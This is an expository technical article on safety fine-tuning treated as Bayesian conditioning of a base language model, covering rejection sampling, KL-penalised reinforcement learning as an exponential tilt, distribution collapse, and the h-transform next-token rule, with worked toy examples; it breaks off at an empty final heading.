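# Safety fine-tuning as conditioning a language model on a property holding

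## What it means to condition a language model on a property

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, it computes a probability for every token (a word, word fragment or punctuation mark) that could come next. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the sampler draws a special end marker or the text reaches a maximum length, and the sampled tokens form the response.

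Multiplying the probabilities of the successive draws gives the probability of the whole response. For a response s with T tokens s₁…s_T,

p₀(s) = p₀(s₁) × p₀(s₂ | s₁) × p₀(s₃ | s₁s₂) × …

and so on up to the last token. The bar means "given", and every factor also depends on the prompt, which the notation leaves out. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "thanks" 0.5 after "No", and the end marker 0.9 after that. The response "No thanks" then has probability 0.09. Do this for every possible response and the results add up to 1. So a program that only ever looks one token ahead still defines a probability distribution over complete responses.

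Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text. The resulting base model, p₀, will continue a text with insults or bomb-making instructions if that is a likely continuation. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to stop this. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes fine-tuning as a Bayesian update that starts from the base model's distribution and treats the wish for good behaviour as evidence. In the simplest case, the evidence is that the response has some property, such as being harmless. This view interests people who work on AI safety because it defines a precise target distribution, which lets them ask how far a trained model is from the target separately from whether the target is right.

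### Bayes' rule for whole responses

A property here is a yes-or-no fact about a complete response, such as "contains nothing harmful". It can't be observed directly, so in practice a judge decides whether it holds. The judge can be a classifier, a model trained to predict human ratings, or a hand-written rule. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model trained to label responses safe or unsafe. If a judge returns a graded score, a threshold turns it into a yes or a no, as *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) does with an estimate of a response's risk. Judges make mistakes, but the definitions are easier to follow if we assume for now that the judge is always right.

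The potential φ(s) is a non-negative number attached to each complete response. For a yes-or-no property it is 1 if the response has the property and 0 if it does not. Bayes' rule reads

P(s | property) = P(s) × P(property | s) / P(property).

Each piece has a plain meaning. P(s) is the base model's probability p₀(s). P(property | s) is φ(s), because once the whole response is in view nothing remains uncertain. P(property) is the chance that a response drawn from the base model has the property, which is the sum of p₀(s)φ(s) over all responses. This sum is the normalising constant, Z. Putting the pieces together gives the conditioned distribution, or target:

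σ(s) = p₀(s)φ(s) / Z.

*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) uses the traditional Bayesian names for the same parts: p₀ is the prior, φ the likelihood, Z the evidence and σ the posterior. The symbols follow *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), which also points out that every prompt has its own Z. If the property is harmlessness, Z might be very close to 1 for a request for a soup recipe, but it could be tiny for a request for help poisoning someone if the model tends to comply.

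Writing a prompt is also called "conditioning" a model, but it is much easier than conditioning on a property of the finished text. A prompt fixes the beginning of the text, and the model generates the rest from left to right as usual, whereas a property of the finished text depends on tokens that do not exist yet. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) show that computing Z, the probability that a response has the property, can be hard even when the property is just having an exact length. They construct a model that first writes m random bits and reads them as true-or-false values for the m variables of a logical formula. If the values make the formula true, the model stops immediately; otherwise it writes one more token first. The probability of the shorter length is then the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2^m. Anyone who could compute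 Z exactly for every such model could therefore count the solutions of any logical formula, which has no known efficient method. This result concerns exact values in the worst case. If Z is not too small, one can estimate it well enough by sampling a few thousand responses and counting those with the property.

### A model that writes a, b and c

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use a toy model that is small enough to write out in full. It has three tokens, a, b and c, and picks each with probability 1/3 at every position, whatever came before. The property is "contains no c". For responses of two letters there are nine strings:

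| String | Base model p₀ | Potential φ | Target σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/9 | 1 | 1/4 |
| ab | 1/9 | 1 | 1/4 |
| ac | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 1/9 | 1 | 1/4 |
| bb | 1/9 | 1 | 1/4 |
| bc | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| ca | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| cb | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| cc | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |

Four strings have the property, so Z = 4/9, and dividing 1/9 by 4/9 gives 1/4.

The most important feature of conditioning is that it preserves the relative probabilities of the responses that have the property. This is hard to see in a uniform model, so consider one that picks a with probability 1/2 and b and c with probability 1/4 each. The four permitted strings aa, ab, ba and bb have base probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to Z = 9/16. Conditioning removes every response that lacks the property and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1/Z, so these four become 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The string aa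 is still four times as likely as bb.

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* that conditioning is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of everything that satisfies the condition. This is mostly an advantage for a fine-tuned model. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but can otherwise behave as before. Conditioning achieves this with no loss of fluency or variety among the clean responses. But it doesn't improve those responses. If a base model's harmless responses to some prompt are mostly evasive or garbled, the conditioned model's will be too, in the same proportions. And a response that has zero probability under the base model, however good it would have been, still has zero probability after conditioning.

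### Tilting by a reward

Much fine-tuning uses a graded reward instead of a yes-or-no property. The corresponding potential is φ(s) = exp(β·reward(s)), where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the reward counts. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the resulting tilt as its idealised picture of what training on a reward produces. Conventions for β vary in the literature. Korbak and colleagues divide the reward by β, so a large β in their formulas means a weak tilt, the opposite of its effect here.

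A tilt with finite β never sets a string's probability to zero. Suppose the reward in the earlier uniform two-letter model is 1 for strings without c and 0 for the rest. With β = 2, each good string gets weight e² ≈ 7.39 and each bad string gets weight 1, so the five bad strings together still have 14.5% of the probability. Their share falls to 0.8% at β = 5 and to about one part in 17,600 at β = 10. The tilt becomes conditioning only in the limit of infinite β.

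That limit is also special to a reward with two values. When the reward is graded, raising β shifts probability among the acceptable responses too, towards those with the highest scores, and in the limit nothing survives except the top scorers. So a very strong tilt towards a "harmlessness score" is not the same thing as conditioning on harmlessness. (The normalising constant changes its meaning as well. In the example with β = 2 it is about 3.84, which is plainly not a probability.)

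### Sampling by throwing away failures

Rejection sampling is a simple way to draw exactly from the conditioned distribution. We generate a complete response from the base model, keep it if the judge passes it, and otherwise start again. The probability that a single try produces the response s and passes is p₀(s)φ(s), and the probability that a try passes at all is Z. A passing response is therefore s with probability p₀(s)φ(s)/Z, which is σ(s). This method requires no training and no knowledge of Z.

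If each try succeeds with probability Z, this method takes 1/Z tries on average. In the abc model, a string of T letters avoids c with probability Z = (2/3)^T, so the average number of tries grows exponentially with length. Two letters take 9/4 tries on average, ten take about 58, and a hundred take about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Z does not have to fall like this. If the chance of a violation is one in a million at each token, a thousand-token response still passes 99.9% of the time. For demanding properties, though, the toy model is plausible. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for a sentence without the letter "e". Of 10,000 responses, each 32 tokens long, six qualified, or about one in 1,700. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) puts the acceptance rate below 1% in many domains with strict formats.

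Safety training has the same problem on the prompts that matter, because a model inclined to comply with harmful requests produces few responses that the judge will accept. Lee and colleagues get around this by adding an instruction to tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. Far more responses can then pass, but they come from a differently prompted model, so their relative probabilities may shift and they no longer match the target exactly. The paper bounds the size of that shift.

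Rohatgi and colleagues prove, for tilts, that even a clever method that only scores finished responses needs, in the worst case, a number of scores that grows in proportion to the largest value of σ(s)/p₀(s), which is 1/Z for a yes-or-no property. A method can do much better only by using information about unfinished responses. Parys and colleagues do this for formal grammars, where a quick test can detect that no continuation of a beginning will satisfy the grammar. Their sampler records each such beginning and never enters it again, and its output still follows the conditioned distribution exactly. In tests that generated inputs for finding software bugs, it reduced rejection rates to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, while a simpler adaptive method sometimes stayed above 99% after 1,000. No comparable test exists for detecting that an unfinished paragraph can no longer turn out harmless.

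### Measuring the distance between two distributions

There are two standard measures of how far a model is from the target. One is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the two-letter abc model, the event with the largest gap is "contains a c", which has probability 5/9 under the base model and 0 under the target, so the distance is 5/9. For any yes-or-no property, the distance between the base model and the target is 1 − Z.

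Lee and colleagues infer from this that conditioning can change a model's average score by at most 1 − Z on any measure that scores responses between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer to a maths question is correct. For example, if the judge accepts 99% of a model's responses to an ordinary question (Z = 0.99), conditioning on the judge's approval can lower accuracy on that question by at most one percentage point.

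The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of p from q averages the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = sum over s of p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s)).

Each permitted string in the two-letter example has probability 1/4 under the target σ and 1/9 under the base model p₀. The ratio is always 9/4, so KL(σ‖p₀) = log(9/4), or about 0.81 with natural logarithms. In general, KL(σ‖p₀) = −log Z, so rejection sampling takes exp(KL(σ‖p₀)) tries on average. Each extra letter adds about 0.41 to the divergence and multiplies the average number of tries by 1.5.

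The order of the two distributions matters. KL(p₀‖σ) is infinite because the base model sometimes writes a c and the target never does. With the model first, the KL divergence from a yes-or-no target is also infinite for any trained model that gives a forbidden response even a minute probability, as ordinary language models do because they leave some probability on every token. This holds even if the total variation distance between the model and the target is one in a billion.

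KL divergence also gives a sense in which the conditioned distribution is the smallest possible change. Lee and colleagues show that for any distribution r that produces only acceptable responses,

KL(r‖p₀) = −log Z + KL(r‖σ).

The first term is the same for every such distribution, and the second is zero only when r is σ. A two-letter model that always writes "aa" also never writes a c, but its divergence from the base model is log 9, or about 2.20. The first term contributes 0.81, and the second contributes 1.39 because the model never writes ab, ba or bb. Similarly, a chatbot that answers every prompt with the same stock refusal satisfies a harmlessness condition but never gives any of the other harmless responses.

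## How fine-tuning with a KL penalty aims at the conditioned model

Rejection sampling discards unacceptable responses every time a user asks a question, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights once so that acceptable responses become likely on the first try. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

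The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this second stage typically includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because a model trained on reward alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reference is often a model that has already learned from written examples, so p₀ here means whichever model the penalty refers to. If q is the distribution of the model in training, the algorithm tries to maximise

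J(q) = β × (average reward under q) − KL(q‖p₀).

Most papers instead multiply the penalty by a coefficient, which equals 1/β here.

### Why the optimum is a tilt

The target is σ(s) = p₀(s)·exp(β·reward(s))/Z, the tilt from the previous section. Taking the logarithm of q(s)/σ(s) gives

log(q(s)/σ(s)) = log(q(s)/p₀(s)) − β·reward(s) + log Z.

Now average both sides over responses drawn from q. The left side becomes KL(q‖σ). On the right, the first term becomes KL(q‖p₀), the second becomes β times the average reward, and log Z stays as it is because it doesn't depend on the response. Rearranging,

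J(q) = log Z − KL(q‖σ).

Since log Z doesn't depend on q either, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(q‖σ). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the maximum of J is log Z, and only σ attains it. Korbak and colleagues made this result well known for language models, but *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that it is older, and that the same proof underlies a standard method in Bayesian statistics.

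The uniform model over two-letter strings of a, b and c illustrates the identity, again with a reward of 1 for strings without a c and 0 for the rest.

| Model | J at β = 2 | J at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 0.89 | 4.44 |
| Always writes "aa" | −0.20 | 7.80 |
| Conditioned on "contains no c" | 1.19 | 9.18907 |
| Tilt with the same β | 1.35 | 9.18913 |

The last row equals log Z. At β = 2, always writing "aa" earns the full reward every time but scores worse than not training, because its divergence from the base model is 2.20. At β = 10, it scores well above the base model but still below the conditioned model, which by then is almost as good as the optimum.

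### The tilt as a Bayesian posterior

To read this as Bayesian inference, we need exp(β·reward) to be a probability, so it can't exceed 1. Subtracting a constant from every reward changes Z but not σ, so we can set the reward to 0 for safe responses and −1 for unsafe ones. We can then treat exp(β·reward) as the probability that an imperfect judge accepts a response, which is 1 for a safe response and e^(−β) for an unsafe one. The distribution σ is then exactly the posterior we would get on learning that the judge had accepted the response. At β = 10, the judge accepts about one unsafe response in 22,000.

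With the rewards shifted in this way, Z is the probability of the evidence, and J is at most log Z. Statisticians call a quantity like J an evidence lower bound. Variational inference searches a manageable family of distributions for the one with the highest lower bound, which is also the one closest to the posterior in KL(q‖σ). Here the family is every distribution the network can represent with some setting of its weights. The gap between log Z and J is the remaining KL divergence. Measuring it requires an estimate of Z, which sequential Monte Carlo can supply.

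Korbak and colleagues admit that their account leaves some regularities unexplained, including the tendency of average reward to grow during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. A short calculation suggests that the Bayesian view can partly explain this. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed with variance v, a tilt of strength β raises the average reward by βv at a divergence of β²v/2, so the gain is √(2v) times the square root of the divergence. This explains the observation only if training passes close to the tilted distributions, which nothing above guarantees.

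### Distribution collapse

Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward. The model that maximises it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had explored every possible response. They cite earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, story generation and code generation, where maximising reward made models less fluent and more repetitive.

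The argument has to change when the reward is yes-or-no. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every model that produces only acceptable responses then earns the same average reward of 1. The conditioned model therefore ties with a chatbot that always gives the same stock refusal, so the reward doesn't require collapse, but it doesn't prevent it either. Even a very weak KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the conditioned model, because it is the closest to p₀ of all the distributions that produce only acceptable responses.

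### How strong a tilt has to be

For a reward of 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones, Dymetman gives the failure rate of the tilt in closed form. If the base model fails with probability f, the tilt fails with probability

f / (f + (1 − f)·e^β).

The tilted model's failure rate is also its total variation distance from the conditioned model. Setting β = 10 reduces a base failure rate of 1% to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

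That sounds reassuring, but training normally uses one β for all prompts, and f varies enormously between them. The following failure rates come from the formula:

| Base failure rate | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007% | 0.00005% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 99% | 40% | 0.45% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.99% | 98.5% | 31% | 0.002% |

On a prompt where the base model almost always complies with a harmful request, a model tilted with β = 10 still fails nearly a third of the time. Better training wouldn't lower this rate, because it is the failure rate at the objective's optimum. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired success rate first and calculating β from it, which requires estimating how often the base model succeeds.

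Many training runs use much larger values of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a penalty coefficient of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to β = 1,000. With a yes-or-no reward, a tilt that strong is indistinguishable from conditioning on success, for any prompt where the base model has a realistic chance of succeeding. With a graded reward, the target overwhelmingly favors the highest-scoring responses. If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their scores differ by 0.1, the target makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

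### What a network can reach

This optimum is over all possible distributions, and a real network can only approach it. To choose each token as σ would, the network has to compute how well the rest of the response is likely to turn out. Soft value functions express this quantity, and a network may be unable to compute it. Dymetman cites proofs that for some language models and simple judges, no model of the same kind can match the conditioned distribution. Training can also stop improving the network before it reaches the best available weights.

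Aiming directly at the conditioned model doesn't solve this, because KL(q‖σ) is then infinite for ordinary language models. Reinforcement learning has to aim at a tilt with finite β instead, and Dymetman uses a toy model to show how increasing β can then backfire. The model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a response is acceptable if the first token equals the last. About 35% of the base model's responses are acceptable. In the model being trained, the choice of the third token can depend only on the second, so the model can't represent the conditioned distribution, where the third token has to match the first.

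Dymetman computed everything exactly, so there is no sampling noise. At β = 5, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 10, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The conditioned model gives about 49% of its probability to the six acceptable responses besides those three, while the trained model gives them almost none. The trained model's total variation distance from the conditioned model settles near 0.67 for large β, though the same handicapped model could reach about 0.37 with different weights.

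Even a model that could represent the target collapsed at large β, because the steep early gains in success rate pulled it towards a single response. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. This is a toy example with 27 responses, and Dymetman presents the extension to large networks as a qualitative prediction. But it shows that a model can have a perfect success rate and still be far from the target.

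### Mode-seeking and mass-covering training

When a network can't match the target exactly, the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines which errors it makes. Reinforcement learning minimises the direction KL(q‖σ), which is an average over the responses that the trained model writes. Writing responses that are very unlikely under σ increases this divergence a lot. Leaving out part of σ increases it fairly little, because the increase comes only from moving that part's probability to other responses. Researchers call this direction mode-seeking because a limited model tends to settle on one peak, or mode, of the target.

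KL(σ‖q) averages over the target's responses instead. The divergence is infinite if the model gives any of them zero probability, so minimising it pushes the model to cover them all, and researchers call this direction mass-covering. It penalises bad responses only slightly. If a model produces every acceptable response in the right proportions but puts a fraction ε of its probability on unacceptable ones, its divergence from a yes-or-no target is −log(1 − ε), which is roughly ε for small ε.

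Suppose half of a base model's responses are unsafe, and fine-tuning could produce either of two imperfect models. A narrow model never writes anything unsafe, but it has lost half of the safe responses, weighted by their probability under the base model. A leaky model keeps all the safe responses in their original proportions, but 5% of its responses are unsafe.

| | KL(q‖σ), tilt with β = 10 | KL(q‖σ), tilt with β = 20 | KL(σ‖q), conditioned target |
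|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Leaky model | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The mode-seeking direction favours the leaky model at β = 10 and the narrow one at β = 20, while the mass-covering direction always favours the leaky model. Both directions have drawbacks for safety. Mass-covering training barely distinguishes a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, because the divergences differ by only about 0.001. Strong mode-seeking training can remove much of what made the base model useful.

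The simplest mass-covering method is to run rejection sampling on the original model and train the model to predict the accepted responses. When Z is tiny, this leaves little to train on. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) addresses this with distributional policy gradients. The method draws each response s from a proposal distribution, initially the original model, and raises the trained model's log-probability of s with a weight of p₀(s)φ(s) divided by the proposal's probability of s. With the original model as the proposal, the weight is just φ(s), and for a yes-or-no property the method is ordinary training on accepted samples. Once the trained model has improved, it can replace the original model as the proposal, which makes acceptable samples more common. The weights correct for the change of proposal,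 so the target stays the same.

Parshakova and colleagues tested this on 30-bit strings that had to contain a certain pattern. It worked about as well as training on exact samples from the target. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied a version to GPT-2, replacing the proposal with the trained model whenever the trained model was closer to the target. Their framework also handles conditions on the distribution of responses rather than on any single response, such as requiring half of all responses to mention a female character. They again choose the distribution closest to the base model among those that meet the condition, and this distribution is an exponential tilt of the base model.

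Some methods compromise between the two directions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write formal mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and its explicit target is the base model conditioned on correctness. A parameter moves the divergence gradually from mass-covering to mode-seeking. The model is more often right on a single try near the mode-seeking end, but it solves more theorems in 256 tries near the mass-covering end, where it also outperforms every method the paper compares it with, since hard theorems may have only unusual proofs.

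GX-Chen and colleagues think the contrast is often overstated. It holds for models too limited to match the target, but a sufficiently flexible model reaches the target whichever direction of the KL divergence it minimises. If such a model's output lacks variety, the target may be the reason. A tilt, like conditioning, preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers, so if one correct answer starts out 15 times as likely as another, it stays 15 times as likely at every β. Making both answers common requires a different target.

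Mass-covering training can also be worse than mode-seeking training at preserving a model's other abilities. In a simulation in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a model learning a new skill lost much of an old one when it minimised the mass-covering divergence from a target for the new skill, but kept the old skill largely intact when it minimised the mode-seeking divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that mass-covering training pulls probability away from old modes to cover the new target, while mode-seeking training can shift one mode and leave the others in place. This concerns targets that come from outside the model, whereas the conditioned distribution comes from the base model, so covering it means keeping old behaviour.

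### Is the penalty principled?

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty turns reward maximisation into inference, and that this explains why the method works. They point out that reinforcement learning degenerates if the objective doesn't include a divergence from a target distribution, and that minimising such a divergence works well even without reinforcement learning.

In the forum discussion of Korbak's post about the paper, one commenter objected that a model should often converge on the single output that looks best given what it knows. If users want ten different answers, the commenter argued, the developer should reward variety directly, and staying close to a distribution of web text is a strange way to get it. On this view, the KL penalty is an optimisation aid that keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up, so that training doesn't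 exploit the reward model's errors. Another commenter added that a well-tuned algorithm can do without the penalty because it already limits how far the model moves at each step.

The reply was that this assumes developers will eventually be able to reward what they really want. If they can't give good feedback on hard questions, such as whether a statement is true, staying close to existing data protects against optimising for bad feedback. If they want a good predictor of the world, the penalty gives them a principled way to interpret feedback, as selecting one of the predictor's conditional distributions. Korbak's own answer was that the value of staying close to the base model depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. For a decision-maker, that value may be only instrumental.

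The identity holds whatever the developer's reason for adding the penalty, so the algebra can't settle this objection. But the objection is much weaker for a yes-or-no safety condition than for a general measure of quality. The condition "contains nothing harmful" doesn't determine which harmless response to give, and the base model is the obvious source for that information. If the reward captured everything that matters, the commenter would be right and there would be little reason to keep the prior.

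Some experimental evidence favours the optimisation reading. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, collapsed without its KL penalty when rewards were sparse. The penalty measured divergence from the recent version of the model that had generated the data. There was no separate base model, so the penalty can't have represented a prior belief about good text.

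### Training with and without the penalty today

Published work is split on whether to use a KL penalty, but penalties remain common when the reward comes from human preferences or safety judgements. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tunes β during safety training to keep the model helpful while limiting its divergence from the reference. Within that limit, models that had moved further from the reference kept more of their safety when they were later fine-tuned on other tasks. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) also penalises divergence from a fixed reference.

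For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, several groups have dropped the penalty as needlessly restrictive. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that the penalty made no noticeable difference to training. In *APO* (2025), by contrast, a model without the penalty did better at most steps, but its reasoning later deteriorated as it forgot earlier knowledge, while the penalised model kept improving.

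*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference, because otherwise the penalty grows until the model hardly changes. If training reaches its optimum before each reset and the resulting model becomes the new reference, the second stage multiplies p₀·exp(β·reward) by exp(β·reward) again. After n stages, the target is proportional to p₀·exp(nβ·reward). In Bayesian terms, this is equivalent to updating on the same evidence n times. For a yes-or-no reward, the target approaches the conditioned model as n grows.

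Without a penalty, a yes-or-no reward has no single optimal model, so the result depends on how the algorithm updates the model. For a model that can represent any distribution, an idealised method called natural gradient ascent changes the log-probability of each response at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After time t the model is exactly the tilt with β = t, so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, analyse reasoning models on the assumption that training follows such a path. The equivalence also fits a remark in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which endorses the Bayesian reading but notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

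Ordinary gradient ascent favours acceptable responses that are already more likely. If each response has its own adjustable weight, that weight grows at a rate that is also proportional to the response's current probability. So if one acceptable response starts out four times as likely as another, its weight at first grows four times as fast, and the ratio between their probabilities widens. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), unpenalised training ends with only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

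But real training may stop long before that point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with a yes-or-no reward and no penalty. The model learned the new tasks while its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised training on answers from other sources moved the model further from its starting point and lowered those scores much more.

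They also built a small image task in which a network had to name any digit of the right parity, so an even digit could correctly receive any even label. The task was simple enough to compute the conditioned distribution, which is the fully correct distribution closest to the original model. Supervised training on labels from that distribution preserved an older skill, classifying pictures of clothing, better than reinforcement learning did. Unpenalised reinforcement learning had stayed fairly close to the original model, but the distribution it found was a worse target than the conditioned one. If a chatbot is trained for long on a yes-or-no safety reward without a penalty, a stock refusal that is already the likeliest harmless response to a prompt may become the only one.

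## The exact next-token rule: h-transforms and soft value functions

Bayes' rule defines the conditioned distribution over whole responses, but a fine-tuned language model writes one token at a time. To match that distribution, the model has to turn a condition on the finished response into a probability for each next token. An exact formula gives these probabilities using only the base model and the chance that the response will end up with the property, given the tokens so far.

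### Deriving the rule

Let x be the prefix, the part of the response written so far, and let xv be x followed by the token v. Let h(x) be the probability that the finished response has the property if the base model writes everything after x. Before the first token, h equals Z. For a finished response s, h equals φ(s), which is 1 or 0.

Adding up the target's probabilities, p₀(s)φ(s)/Z, over all responses that start with x gives the probability that a response drawn from the target starts with x. Every term in the sum contains the factor p₀(x). What remains is the average of φ over the base model's continuations of x, which is h(x). So

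σ(starts with x) = p₀(x)h(x) / Z.

The probability that v comes next is the probability of starting with xv divided by the probability of starting with x. Z cancels, and p₀(xv)/p₀(x) is just the base model's probability of v after x:

σ(v | x) = p₀(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x).

This works for every prefix with h(x) above zero, which includes every prefix the conditioned model can write. The conditioned distribution is therefore also a next-token model. Its probability for each token is the base model's probability multiplied by the ratio of the chance of success after that token to the chance before it. For example, if opening with "Sure" halves the chance of a harmless ending, the conditioned model is half as likely as the base model to open with "Sure".

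Mathematicians call this rule Doob's h-transform, after Joseph Doob, who introduced it in the 1950s to study Brownian motion conditioned on where it leaves a region. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove the rule for language models that must follow a formal grammar. Doob's transform normally applies to Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one. A language model is a Markov chain if we count the whole prefix as the current state.

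For the property "contains exactly one c" in the uniform two-letter model of a, b and c, h is 4/9 at the start, 2/3 after a c, and 1/3 after an a or a b. The conditioned model therefore starts with c with probability 1/3 × (2/3)/(4/9) = 1/2, and with a or b with probability 1/4 each. After an a or a b it always writes a c, and after a c it never does, so its second letter depends on the first, unlike the base model's. The strings ac, bc, ca and cb each get probability 1/4, the same as when the distribution over whole strings is conditioned directly.

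The values of h at neighbouring positions are linked. The chance of success now is the average of the chances one token later, weighted by how likely the base model is to write each token:

h(x) = sum over v of p₀(v | x) × h(xv).

The judge gives h for finished responses, and this recursion gives h for every shorter prefix, working backwards from the last token. The recursion also ensures that the conditioned model's next-token probabilities add up to 1.

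For a yes-or-no property, h is at most 1, so conditioning multiplies a token's probability by at most 1/h(x). If a request for a soup recipe has a 99% chance of a harmless answer, conditioning can multiply the probability of any first token by at most about 1.01. If a harmful request has a 1% chance of a harmless answer, the limit is 100.

Sampling is fast when the values of h are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a sampler that proposes a token from the base model, accepts it with a probability proportional to h(xv), and otherwise proposes another. To avoid the letter c in the abc model, it needs an average of 1.5 proposals per letter, or 150 for a string of 100 letters. Generating whole strings and rejecting those that contain c takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ tries.

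The proof also applies to models that don't write from left to right. *D-DOIT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same transform to masked diffusion models, which generate text or DNA by filling in a row of blanks over many steps. The rule assumes that the model makes all the random choices itself. That assumption fails when, for example, a web search supplies part of the text.

### Three names for the same quantity

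The derivation also works for a tilt. The potential is then exp(β·reward), and h(x) is its expected value when the base model finishes the response. Researchers in different fields have their own names for this quantity:

| Field | Name | Relation to h | Value for a finished response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability theory | h | h(x) | φ(s) |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | optimal twist, ψ*_t | h(x), up to a constant factor | φ(s), up to a constant factor |
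| Reinforcement learning | soft value, V | (1/β) × log h(x) | reward(s) |

Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial responses in parallel and uses a score, called a twist function, to decide which ones to copy. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best twist function is the expected potential. It is still optimal when multiplied by a constant that depends only on the prefix's length, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

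The soft value is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. Putting h = exp(βV) into the recursion and taking logarithms gives

V(x) = (1/β) × log( sum over v of p₀(v | x) × exp(β·V(xv)) ),

and the next-token rule becomes

σ(v | x) = p₀(v | x) × exp(β·(V(xv) − V(x))).

This equation is the soft Bellman equation. In reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values one step later. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for text, the soft Bellman equation follows directly from the chain rule of probability. A growing text never returns to an earlier prefix, so a single pass backward from the complete texts gives the only solution. In many other settings, solving the equation takes repeated approximation because the system can return to an earlier state.

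Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) derive a more general recursion from a different problem in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*. They maximise the chance that at least one of several sampled answers passes a test, while requiring the answers to stay varied and plausible. Their recursion raises the base model's probabilities to a power, and it reduces to the soft Bellman equation above when that power is 1.

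### A soft average, not a maximum

Ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, defines the value of a state as the best outcome reachable from it. Conditioning needs the soft average instead. Suppose the base model finishes some prefix with a reward of 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 for every β, but the soft value is 0.017 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 10 and 0.95 at β = 100.

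Even at β = 100, the maximum is not a good enough substitute for the soft value. The next-token rule multiplies the value by β before exponentiating, which turns the small gap of 0.046 back into a factor of 100. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write this prefix or another that always leads to a reward of 1. The conditioned model is 100 times as likely to write the other prefix, while a rule based on the maximum would make them equally likely.

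We can still see the soft value as a kind of optimum. The identity for the KL-penalised objective also applies to the rest of a response if we treat the prefix as part of the prompt, so β·V(x) is the highest value the objective can reach from x onwards. A prefix with only a few good continuations has a lower soft value because steering towards them means moving far from the base model.

In the definition of h, the base model must write the continuation. The conditioned model succeeds from every prefix it can reach, so its success rate is 1 for promising and poor prefixes alike.

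### Why blocking bad tokens is not conditioning

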